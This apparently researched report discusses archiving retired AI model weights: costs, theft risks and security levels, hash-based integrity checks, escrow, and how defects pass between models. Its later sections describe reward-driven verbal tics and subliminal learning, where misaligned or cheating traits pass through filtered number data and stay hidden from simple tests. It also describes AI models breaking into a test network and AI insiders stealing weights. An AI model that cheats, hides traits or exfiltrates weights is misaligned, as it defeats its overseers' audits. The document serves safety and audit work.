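AI companies often keep the size of their models secret, so this example uses a model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, one copy takes up 2,000 GB and three copies take up 6,000 GB. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists Amazon's cheapest cold storage at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month in 2026. Storing three copies therefore costs $5.94 a month, or about $71 a year.

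Training states are larger than the weights alone. A common arrangement uses 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights, 4 for a more precise copy of them, and 4 each for two running averages that the optimizer maintains. The total of 14 bytes is an assumption, since developers use different optimizers and some store these values in fewer bits. At 14 bytes per parameter, one training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB. A hundred training states take up 1,400 TB, and storing three copies of each takes 4,200 TB.

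| What the developer keeps | One copy | Three copies | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | 6 TB | $71 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 200 TB | 600 TB | $7,128 |
| 100 checkpoints, full training state | 1,400 TB | 4,200 TB | $49,896 |

Everything in the table scales with the number of parameters, so a model with five trillion parameters would cost five times as much. Training text adds comparatively little. Twenty trillion tokens at 4 bytes each would take up 80 TB, and storing three copies would cost about $2,850 a year.

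Bostrom and Shulman thought it might be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of an AI system's budget on preserving it. The $50,000 for a hundred training states is 0.1% of $50 million, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so even the largest archive in the table is affordable by that standard. Anthropic's pledge describes preservation as low-cost, and these figures support that description, at least for storage.

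The real bill would be higher than this estimate. At a standard rate of $0.02 per gigabyte, AWS would also charge about $40 to retrieve the final weights and $280 to retrieve one training state. Retrieval takes between 12 and 48 hours. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, customers also pay for a temporary readable copy while they use it, and for at least 180 days of storage even if they delete the files sooner. The estimate also leaves out staff, encryption and tamper checks.

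A sensible developer would store the three copies with more than one company, and other providers may charge more. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a "cold tier" at $0.010 per gibibyte, a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte. At that rate, the three copies of the final weights would cost about $670 a year, and the three copies of the training states about $470,000. The cost of storing the final weights is still trivial, but the cost of storing the training states might lead a developer to keep fewer of them, or to keep just the weights for most checkpoints and full training states around the important stages.

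Prices may also change over the decades a pledge is supposed to last, although AWS has charged the same $0.00099 since it announced the service (AWS, 2019). AWS replicates the data across at least three separate zones.

In 2026, 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reported that the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and academic archivists were struggling to find hard drives or paying extremely high prices for them. But even if the AWS price rose tenfold, storing the final weights would cost only about $710 a year.

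### The price of running the model again

Running the model takes far more expensive equipment than storing it. All the weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, with room left for the text the model is processing. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025), a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2.1 TB of this memory. The 16-bit weights would fill almost all of it, so a cautious estimate is two machines, or 16 chips.

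AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists one such machine at $112.32 an hour in 2026, or about $225 for two. Nebius charges $9.50 an hour per B300 chip, or $152 for 16. If the company had served the model in a smaller format, the audit could use fewer or cheaper chips. vLLM's guide recommends 16 H200 chips for Kimi K2 at 8 bits, and Discoverer runs the 4-bit Kimi K2.6 on eight. The price ranges in the table are for an assumed 48 hours of chip use, with Nebius's price at the low end and AWS's at the high end.

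| Format of the weights | Chips | Per hour | 48-hour audit | Running all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 B300 | $152–225 | $7,300–10,800 | $1.3–2.0 million |
| 8-bit | 16 H200 | $86–96 | $4,100–4,600 | $760,000–840,000 |
| 4-bit | 8 H200 | $43–48 | $2,100–2,300 | $380,000–420,000 |

An auditor should not choose the 4-bit version just because it is cheaper. If customers used the 16-bit model, rounding its weights to 4 bits could hide a small fault or introduce a difference that the 16-bit model didn't have.

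Two days is a guess, and the actual time depends on the number of prompts the auditors use and the length of the answers. Loading the model need not take much of that time. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3, with 1.56 TB of weights, was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. That test used 32 H100 chips at $64 an hour in total, less than half of what Nebius charges for the same number. The choice of provider can therefore affect the cost as much as the choice of chip.

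Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices rose during 2026, by 160% for an H200 and 120% for a B200. If prices doubled again, the 16-bit audit would cost roughly $15,000 to $22,000. But audits can usually wait until demand is low. Nebius rents B300 chips that it may take back at any moment from $0.99 an hour each, and at that price 48 hours on 16 chips would cost about $760. A developer would probably prefer to run secret weights on chips it already controls, in which case it would give up whatever else those chips could have done in the two days.

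Serving the same model to the public all year would cost at least $1.3 million to $2.0 million at these prices, even if hardly anyone used it. Serving ten retired models of that size would cost at least $13 million to $20 million, which fits Anthropic's statement that the cost of public service grows roughly in line with the number of models. Auditing each of the ten for two days a year would cost about $73,000 to $108,000 in total, roughly half a percent of the cost of serving them. The expense of public service is a good reason to retire models, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave them out of its tests.

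### What researchers lose without access

In the biomedical study by Wolfrath and colleagues, about 42% of the mentions involved a model that was already retired or would be within two years. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. OpenAI's models accounted for almost two thirds of all mentions, so one company's retirement schedule affects a large part of the field.

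Wolfrath and colleagues counted retirement dates and did not try to repeat any of the research. Their figure therefore measures how many results nobody will be able to check on the original model, though some of those results might hold up on another. The figure may also be too low, since companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. The researchers recommend that papers include the exact model version used. Where long-term reproducibility matters, they recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper, together with the prompt, the temperature and the required answer format.

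Milička and colleagues collected texts from models before they became unavailable, mainly closed models, reasoning that anyone can run an open-weight model again later. They gave each model 500 English and 676 Czech passages, ran them at temperatures of both 0 and 1, and kept the complete responses, including token probabilities where the provider supplied them. They collected GPT-4.5's responses before OpenAI withdrew the preview in 2025. They were too late for the original GPT-3, which had brought language models to wide attention in 2020, and wrote that it was "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have the weights, but linguists can't use them. The researchers instead used a later model with similar characteristics, which OpenAI has since discontinued too.

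Saved texts are much cheaper to keep than a working model, and they are enough for comparing vocabulary or style. But researchers can't use them to put new questions to the model. If someone in 2030 suspected that GPT-4.5 had passed an odd preference to a later model, the saved texts would help only if one of them happened to show that preference.

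## Keeping stored weights safe for decades

An archive can fail because someone steals the weights, the developer loses them, or the file changes without anyone noticing. Guarding against one failure can make another more likely. A second copy in another city protects against fire but adds another place where the weights could be stolen. Encryption protects against theft, but a developer that loses the key can no longer read the weights.

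### Who would steal an old model

A thief with a model's weights can do almost anything with it that the developer can. Beyond the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights file, and chips to run the model. The developer can't then monitor or restrict what the thief does. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this risk in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and concluded that one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice.

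A retired model is worth much less to most thieves than a new one, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a narrower gap in later tests. Anthropic's recent models have stayed in service for longer than that, so a criminal seeking hacking skills could download an equally capable model before the old one was retired. AISI warns that its tests don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An average gap also offers little reassurance about a model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

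Some thieves would have other reasons. A competitor might want to know how the company builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is usually scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A complete archive, with code, data records and graders, would gather much of it in one place and could be worth more to a competitor than the weights. An attacker might study an old model for weaknesses it shares with the company's current one. And some people, like the supporters of GPT-4o, would want the old model back, and a single sympathetic employee could leak it.

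A retired model also lacks any protections its maker has developed since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in tests of attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This difference matters most if a company puts an old model back into service. It matters less if the weights are stolen, because a thief can retrain either model to stop refusing and run it without the company's separate filters for screening requests.

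### Security levels and what they leave out

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One of the rules for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt them with at least 128-bit strength |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attackers | Keep them on servers, never on laptops |
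| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Use a few central locations, on machines not shared with other organisations |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network |

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. It also considered only theft, leaving loss and alteration outside its scope.

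Ordinary cloud storage, including Amazon's cheapest cold storage, doesn't meet SL3 because many customers share the same machines. A developer that wanted SL3 for its archive would need its own machines or a dedicated service, which would cost more.

Limits on outgoing data slow theft, but they protect small models less than large ones. At SL5, RAND would let at most 50 GB a month leave the isolated network. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit copy, which for a trillion-parameter model is 500 GB and would take ten months to remove. A model with 100 billion parameters would take one month. If a company's older models are smaller than the ones it is currently protecting, it should set a lower limit for them. This is easy in an archive, which has no reason to send out data between audits.

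The most detailed standard since then is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). It describes what companies would have to build to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily agree with all of it. The draft aims to keep models available and unaltered as well as secret, but it has no section on archives. It adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls but skips the catalogue's chapters on contingency planning, which covers backups, and on protecting storage media. Thiergart and colleagues call the draft partial and plan to build the full version on existing government rules, which may fill these gaps.

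Each company also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection. Lower-risk models can run outside the most protected area, so a model could qualify for SL5 at release but not by the time it retires. Judging models by their capabilities alone overlooks other reasons someone might steal the weights.

Stray copies are a more ordinary problem. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers. RAND warns that a thief needs only one copy with weaker security, however well the rest of the system is protected. When a company retires a model, it should therefore check that the archive is complete, then find and delete the working copies that staff made.

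### Cheaper attacks

A test that AISI published in December 2026 suggests how quickly the threat is changing. AISI's experts had spent five months building and securing a simulated company network, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of $168.

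Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

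For an archive, the price matters more than the details of that network. In 2024, RAND sorted attackers by their skill and money, at a time when an expert attack needed a team of experts. Nevo, who led that study, warned in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI would increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI now thinks open-weight models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. If so, a criminal group could soon attempt attacks that only states could carry out when RAND drew up its levels, and an archive meant to last until 2050 also has to withstand the attacks that become possible later.

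An AI may also try to steal stored weights from inside the company. A model in storage isn't running, so it can't copy itself. But *Model weight preservation* quotes Häggström, who also worried about theft by "one of its cousins", which could mean a newer model working on the company's computers. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as an insider threat. They expect defences against foreign spies to help, but their draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

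The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect old systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A restored model is likely to be one of these systems, because engineers may have to install ten-year-old software with publicly known security holes to run it as customers knew it. They should only do this on machines with no outside connection.

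### How developers could lose the files

Separate copies work best when someone checks them and they don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose a developer keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. If engineers check every year and replace any failed copy, they lose the model only if all three fail in the same year, which has about a 0.003% chance of happening over 30 years. If nobody checks, each copy has a 26% chance of failing over the same period, and the chance of losing all three is 1.8%.

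If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a mistake that deletes every copy at once, that adds about 3 percentage points to the risk of losing the weights over 30 years, however carefully engineers check the copies. AWS's separate zones don't protect against this, because one wrong command or a long-unpaid bill could affect all of them. At least one copy should therefore be with a different provider, under an account that the main administrators can't use.

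Storage media also wear out. Hard drives often fail within a decade, and flash drives can lose data after a few years without power. Magnetic tape can last 30 years in a cool, dry room, but new tape drives usually can't read tapes more than a generation or two old. A developer therefore has to move its archive to new media every several years, and could make a mistake each time.

In one common 16-bit format, an error in the last bit changes a weight by less than 1%, which tests are unlikely to detect. But an error in the first bit of the exponent, which sets the number's size, can turn 0.01 into a 37-digit number and ruin the model's answers.

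Losing the key to an encrypted archive is as bad as losing the files. At SL5, RAND would forbid any backup method of recovering a key, so if the key disappears, the data are "lost forever". A company can accept this risk for one of several running copies of a model, but an archive may hold the only copies left.

A safer method is to divide the key among several people. Software draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each of five custodians one point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but any two are compatible with every possible key, so they reveal nothing about it. The key can still be recovered if two custodians lose their points, and a thief would need to obtain three. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting secrets in a similar way so that no employee can act alone on the weights, but for an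 archive the protection against loss is at least as useful.

The developer may also go out of business. Storage is cheap enough that the developer can pay for decades of it in advance, but before it closes it also has to decide who will receive the files and the key and what they may do with them.

### Proving that a file has not changed

An altered file can do more harm than a missing one, because investigators may trust it. An engineer could archive the wrong version by accident, or a company facing a lawsuit could replace a faulty model with a cleaner one. A comparison audit that used either file as its reference model would produce a wrong result, and nobody would know.

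A cryptographic hash function guards against this by turning a file of any size into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A developer and an auditor could use it as follows:

1. Before release, the developer makes a list, called a manifest, of every file in the archive, including the code, tokenizer and template as well as the weights. It computes the hash of each file and writes it beside the file's name.
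2. The developer computes the hash of the manifest. This single value depends on every bit of every file.
3. On release day, the developer publishes the value in several places it doesn't control, such as a newspaper and a national library.
4. Years later, an auditor retrieves the files and computes all the hashes again, with trusted software on a trusted machine.
5. The auditor compares the file hashes with the manifest, and the manifest's hash with the published value. If they all match, the files are the same as on release day.

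At a reading speed of 1 GB per second, hashing 2 TB of weights takes about 33 minutes.

A forger could pass off a different file only by finding one with the same hash. The best publicly known approach for SHA-256 is essentially guessing, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest developer could prepare two files with the same hash before publishing anything. This would take fewer attempts, about 2¹²⁸, but that is still far beyond any computer.

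Older hash functions have failed against this second approach. RAND cites Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, whose makers used a weakness in the MD5 function to disguise it as genuine Microsoft software. Developers can prepare for such failures by publishing hashes from two functions with different designs. If cryptographers begin to doubt one, the developer can publish a new hash while the other is still trustworthy.

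Hashes could also help outsiders check that a retired model still exists. The developer divides the weights into one-megabyte blocks, hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value remains, which it publishes. Later, an outsider requests blocks chosen at random. The developer supplies each block with the 21 or so hashes that connect it to the published value, which it could not do for a block it had lost. If 1% of the blocks were missing, 459 requests would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The outsider would see only 459 MB, about 0.02% of a 2 TB model. Anthropic's pledge lacks such proof, which the company could provide inexpensively by answering a few hundred requests a year.

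A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone first hashed it, but a developer could still publish the hash of one model and serve customers another. To check that customers used the hashed model, an auditor would need the same saved answers that a test restoration requires. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to be able to prove which software they are running, and a similar method might one day link a published hash to a live service.

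The hash also doesn't show that the model was sound on release day. If the model inherited a defect from a teacher model, the defect was in the file from the start, and every later hash check will pass.

When the hashes don't match, the auditor knows that something is different but not why. The cause could be a forger, or an engineer who converted the weights to a new format. RAND recommends that staff frequently compare the computers that protect the weights with a trusted "gold image" of their configuration and investigate every mismatch, even an innocent one. The same rule makes sense for archived models, provided an intact copy exists to replace the damaged one.

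Publishing a hash does have one small drawback: someone buying stolen weights could use it to check that they are genuine.

### Encryption that has to last

Archives use several kinds of cryptography, and a weakness in one need not affect the others. Bulk encryption scrambles the weights, usually with a method called AES, and the same secret key is used to unscramble them. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a network that others can read, for example before the developer sends a copy of the weights to another site. Digital signatures let anyone check who issued a document such as the manifest.

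On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

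It is therefore unclear from the statement whether an encrypted archive is at risk. The weaknesses may be in key exchange and signature methods, since the post-quantum standards replace those and not AES, but neither company has said so. Nor has either said whether any hash function is affected.

Archived weights are most clearly at risk when they are being moved. *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, in Arab News, reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they could. Suppose a developer sends weights to a second site in 2026, and a spy records the transfer. If someone breaks the key exchange in 2035, the spy can read the weights, even if the developer has since improved the archive's encryption. The developer can use post-quantum key exchange, or encrypt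 the files before sending them and carry the key to the other site by hand. It should also check how its storage provider protects the AES keys. If the provider encrypts them with an older public-key method, breaking that method could expose the keys and therefore the weights.

The public evidence about bulk encryption is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version, but the attack did not affect any system in use. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption from SL2 upwards. As far as anyone knows, even a large quantum computer would need around 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key by searching.

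The same Anthropic research also seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. New designs can fail too, so a developer should be able to replace any part of its cryptography without rebuilding the archive. Someone who learned to forge signatures in 2040 could produce a false manifest that appeared to date from 2026, but they couldn't change a hash that newspapers and libraries had printed in 2026. Wide publication is therefore better long-term evidence than a signature alone.

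Secrecy matters less as a model ages and free models overtake it, but confidence that the file is unchanged matters for as long as anyone might want to test the model. A developer with limited time should therefore give hashes at least as much attention as encryption, although security standards focus mostly on encryption.

### Offline storage and audits

The best way to protect stored weights from an attack over a network is to keep them offline, on tapes or drives in a vault, and connect these only when someone needs them. This makes audits slower, but a company can plan a pre-release comparison audit weeks ahead. The bigger drawback is that people rarely check files in a vault, so damage may go unnoticed for years. Scheduled test restorations would let the developer check for damage and run audits at the same time.

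Auditors can sometimes work without a copy of the weights. RAND's recommendations for SL3 would let researchers send text to a model and receive only its answers, which is enough to ask an old and a new model the same questions. RAND also describes a more flexible arrangement in which approved researchers run their own code alongside the weights but can each export at most 1 GB a month.

Methods that look inside the model are harder to combine with strict security. Thiergart and colleagues would put such research in the most protected area, where staff may run only code that coworkers have already tested and signed. Researchers looking for an unknown defect usually try something, look at the result and change the code, and signing every change would make this very slow. Keeping the old model outside the protected area would make it easier to study, but if the new model is inside, auditors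 will have to bring the old one in to compare the two models' internals.

A practical compromise is to keep two encrypted copies offline in different places and a third in an isolated facility with enough chips to run it. For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer might give up the third copy and accept slower audits.

### Who should hold the archive

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep everything. Its staff know how to run the model, and no outsider needs access to its secrets. But the archive may be lost if the company closes, and the company controls the evidence if someone accuses it of releasing a faulty model. Publishing a hash of the weights would stop the company from secretly replacing the file, but it could still claim to have lost it.

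In an escrow arrangement, an independent organisation holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the developer's bankruptcy or a court order. Businesses have long done this with the source code of software they depend on. For weights, one organisation could hold the encrypted files while others held shares of the key, so that none could decrypt the weights alone. The contract would have to specify who may ask for the files, who pays for storage and who tests that the model still runs. An escrow service with models from several developers would be a very attractive target for attackers.

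Under RAND's SL4 rules, third parties should never have access to the weights. An escrow organisation that held only encrypted files might satisfy this rule until it had to release them. Developers of the most capable models may still refuse escrow. They would have a fair argument while those models were new, but a weaker one once free alternatives had overtaken them.

A public archive would publish the weights for anyone to copy. Libraries, universities and hobbyists would hold copies that no single company could delete or alter unnoticed, and any researcher could run an audit. Theft would no longer matter, so RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies of a public model. But the developer would give up its trade secrets and could never withdraw the weights if someone later discovered a dangerous ability.

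A developer could reduce that risk by waiting to publish the weights until open models had matched the old one in every dangerous field it tested. In the meantime, it could place an encrypted copy in a public archive and promise to release the key later. This would protect the files if the company failed, provided someone else held the key. But thieves could also download the copy and keep it until the encryption was broken, so this approach suits only models that the developer would be willing to see published early.

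## How defects pass from one model to the next

An old model can help explain a new model's fault only if faults pass between models. One well-documented example from a commercial product is a habit of talking about goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces through several releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more a few months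 later.

Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from its "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with it as without it.

The system prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the Nerdy style, using a reward signal that scored their answers. Investigators compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. Nobody had intended the reward to favor these creatures, but it gave higher scores to the answers mentioning them in 76.2% of the datasets the investigators audited.

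The remaining third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it measured how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, because the model had carried the habit it learned with the prompt into other settings.

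The habit also spread through reused answers. During reinforcement learning a model generates many answers, and OpenAI used some of these for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. As the reward made goblins more common, more of them ended up in the examples, and training on those examples strengthened the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

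OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

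OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers. The faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the goblin examples. But the habit outlasted the feature that had encouraged it. The investigators relied on usage logs, scored training answers and fine-tuning data. With only the final weights of each model, they could have confirmed that mentions of goblins were increasing but would have struggled to explain why.

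### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out the goblins because the words were there to find. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026, showed that a trait can also pass through data that never mention it. They call this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has five steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, followed when they repeated it:

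1. Give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt.
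5. Ask the student about its favourite animal. Compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from the same model without the trait.

In the original study, the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, as Vo and colleagues note, but students still often acquired the teacher's preference. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student trained only on numbers from a cat-loving teacher might answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

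Worse traits could pass on in the same way. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), student models trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies, also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, as when GPT-4.1 taught GPT-4.1. Vo and colleagues describe the condition slightly more broadly, saying that the two must share a base model or closely match in behaviour.

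Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain the condition. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher and student start from the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount *t*. The teacher's output then changes by roughly *Jt*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

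*s* = *c* *J*ᵀ*J* *t*

where *c* is a small positive number and *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether *s* and *t* point in similar directions, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

*s* · *t* = *c* |*Jt*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. The argument would fail for a student that started from different weights, because its *J* would be different. The proof covers only small steps and doesn't predict how strongly the student will express the trait.

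Van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat the main experiments on GPT-4.1 because the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used is no longer available, so they used three small open-weight models instead. In one of the largest effects, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that expressed admiration for Donald Trump gave Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number sequences of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

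But the effect varied widely. It was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Even in Qwen, some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Nobody has yet explained why some models are much less susceptible.

A favourite animal is also a very simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated ones. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3%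 of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In both of these tests, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. A developer normally has these probabilities only for models it runs itself. Students needed them for one difficult task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network. Those that trained on text alone learned the format of the answers but not how to get them right. Text was enough, though, for the simpler skill of counting letters. A teacher that was good at this answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything about counting or spelling. Training on the rest raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

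Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how simple traits pass from teacher to student. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a particular behaviour. The researchers found that a system prompt about loving an animal acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's number sequences. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher as it wrote the sequences, the students picked up almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why a student built on a different base model usually learns nothing. This explanation is incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues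 found that a single vector could reproduce only part of the more complicated skills.

### Ten generations of owls

These experiments all stop after one student, but the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations. The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 90 examples praising owls. The teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences. A filter removed any that contained words, and the next generation trained on the rest.

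The researchers built three such lineages from different random seeds. They asked each generation 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and automatically counted the answers that mentioned owls. A human checked a sample of 340 answers and agreed with the automatic count on all of them. The table combines the results from the three lineages.

| Model | Owl answers, default system prompt | Owl answers, empty system prompt |
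|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 80% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0% |

The preference for owls dropped most at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and then faded slowly. At generation ten, the three lineages mentioned owls in 18% to 25% of their answers.

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. They compared the teachers' activations with those of the untouched base model on questions about animals, and used the difference as a direction representing the owl training. They then scored each later model by how far it had moved in that direction. For each lineage, they built the direction only from the other two lineages' teachers. With the default system prompt, generation ten still scored about 58% as high as its teachers.

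With an empty system prompt, generation ten never mentioned owls, but the probe gave a positive score on every question in all three lineages, averaging about 27% of the teachers' scores. Counting mentions could still detect the preference without the default prompt, since the teachers mentioned owls in 80% of their answers. Generation one already almost never mentioned them, so the change was not gradual. The students had trained only with the default prompt, and the simplest explanation is that they learned to express the preference only when that prompt was present. A tester who used a different prompt would have concluded that they had no preference for owls.

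The hidden preference could still affect behaviour. The researchers took the internal difference between a generation-ten student and the base model and added it to the base model's activations. With an empty system prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students themselves never mentioned them.

As a control, Vo and colleagues ran two generations of the same process without any owl training. The probe scores were close to zero, and adding the internal difference to the base produced no owls.

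The trait disappeared in a fourth lineage. Its teacher kept writing words when asked for numbers, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter. To test whether the shortage of data caused this, the researchers trained students on just 444 sequences from a successful teacher. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set and 2.5% for the base model on the same questions. The shortage could therefore explain most of the failure. With the default prompt, however, the fourth lineage still had 15% to 18% of its teacher's score on the probe, though a positive score alone doesn't prove that a model has kept a preference it could act on.

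The three successful lineages weren't typical. The researchers fixed one seed in advance but chose the other two because their teachers produced a lot of usable data. They had trained eight teachers the same way, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The decay figures therefore describe three favourable lineages, and a randomly chosen teacher might pass on much less. The study also covers only one harmless trait in one small model, and every generation restarted from the same base.

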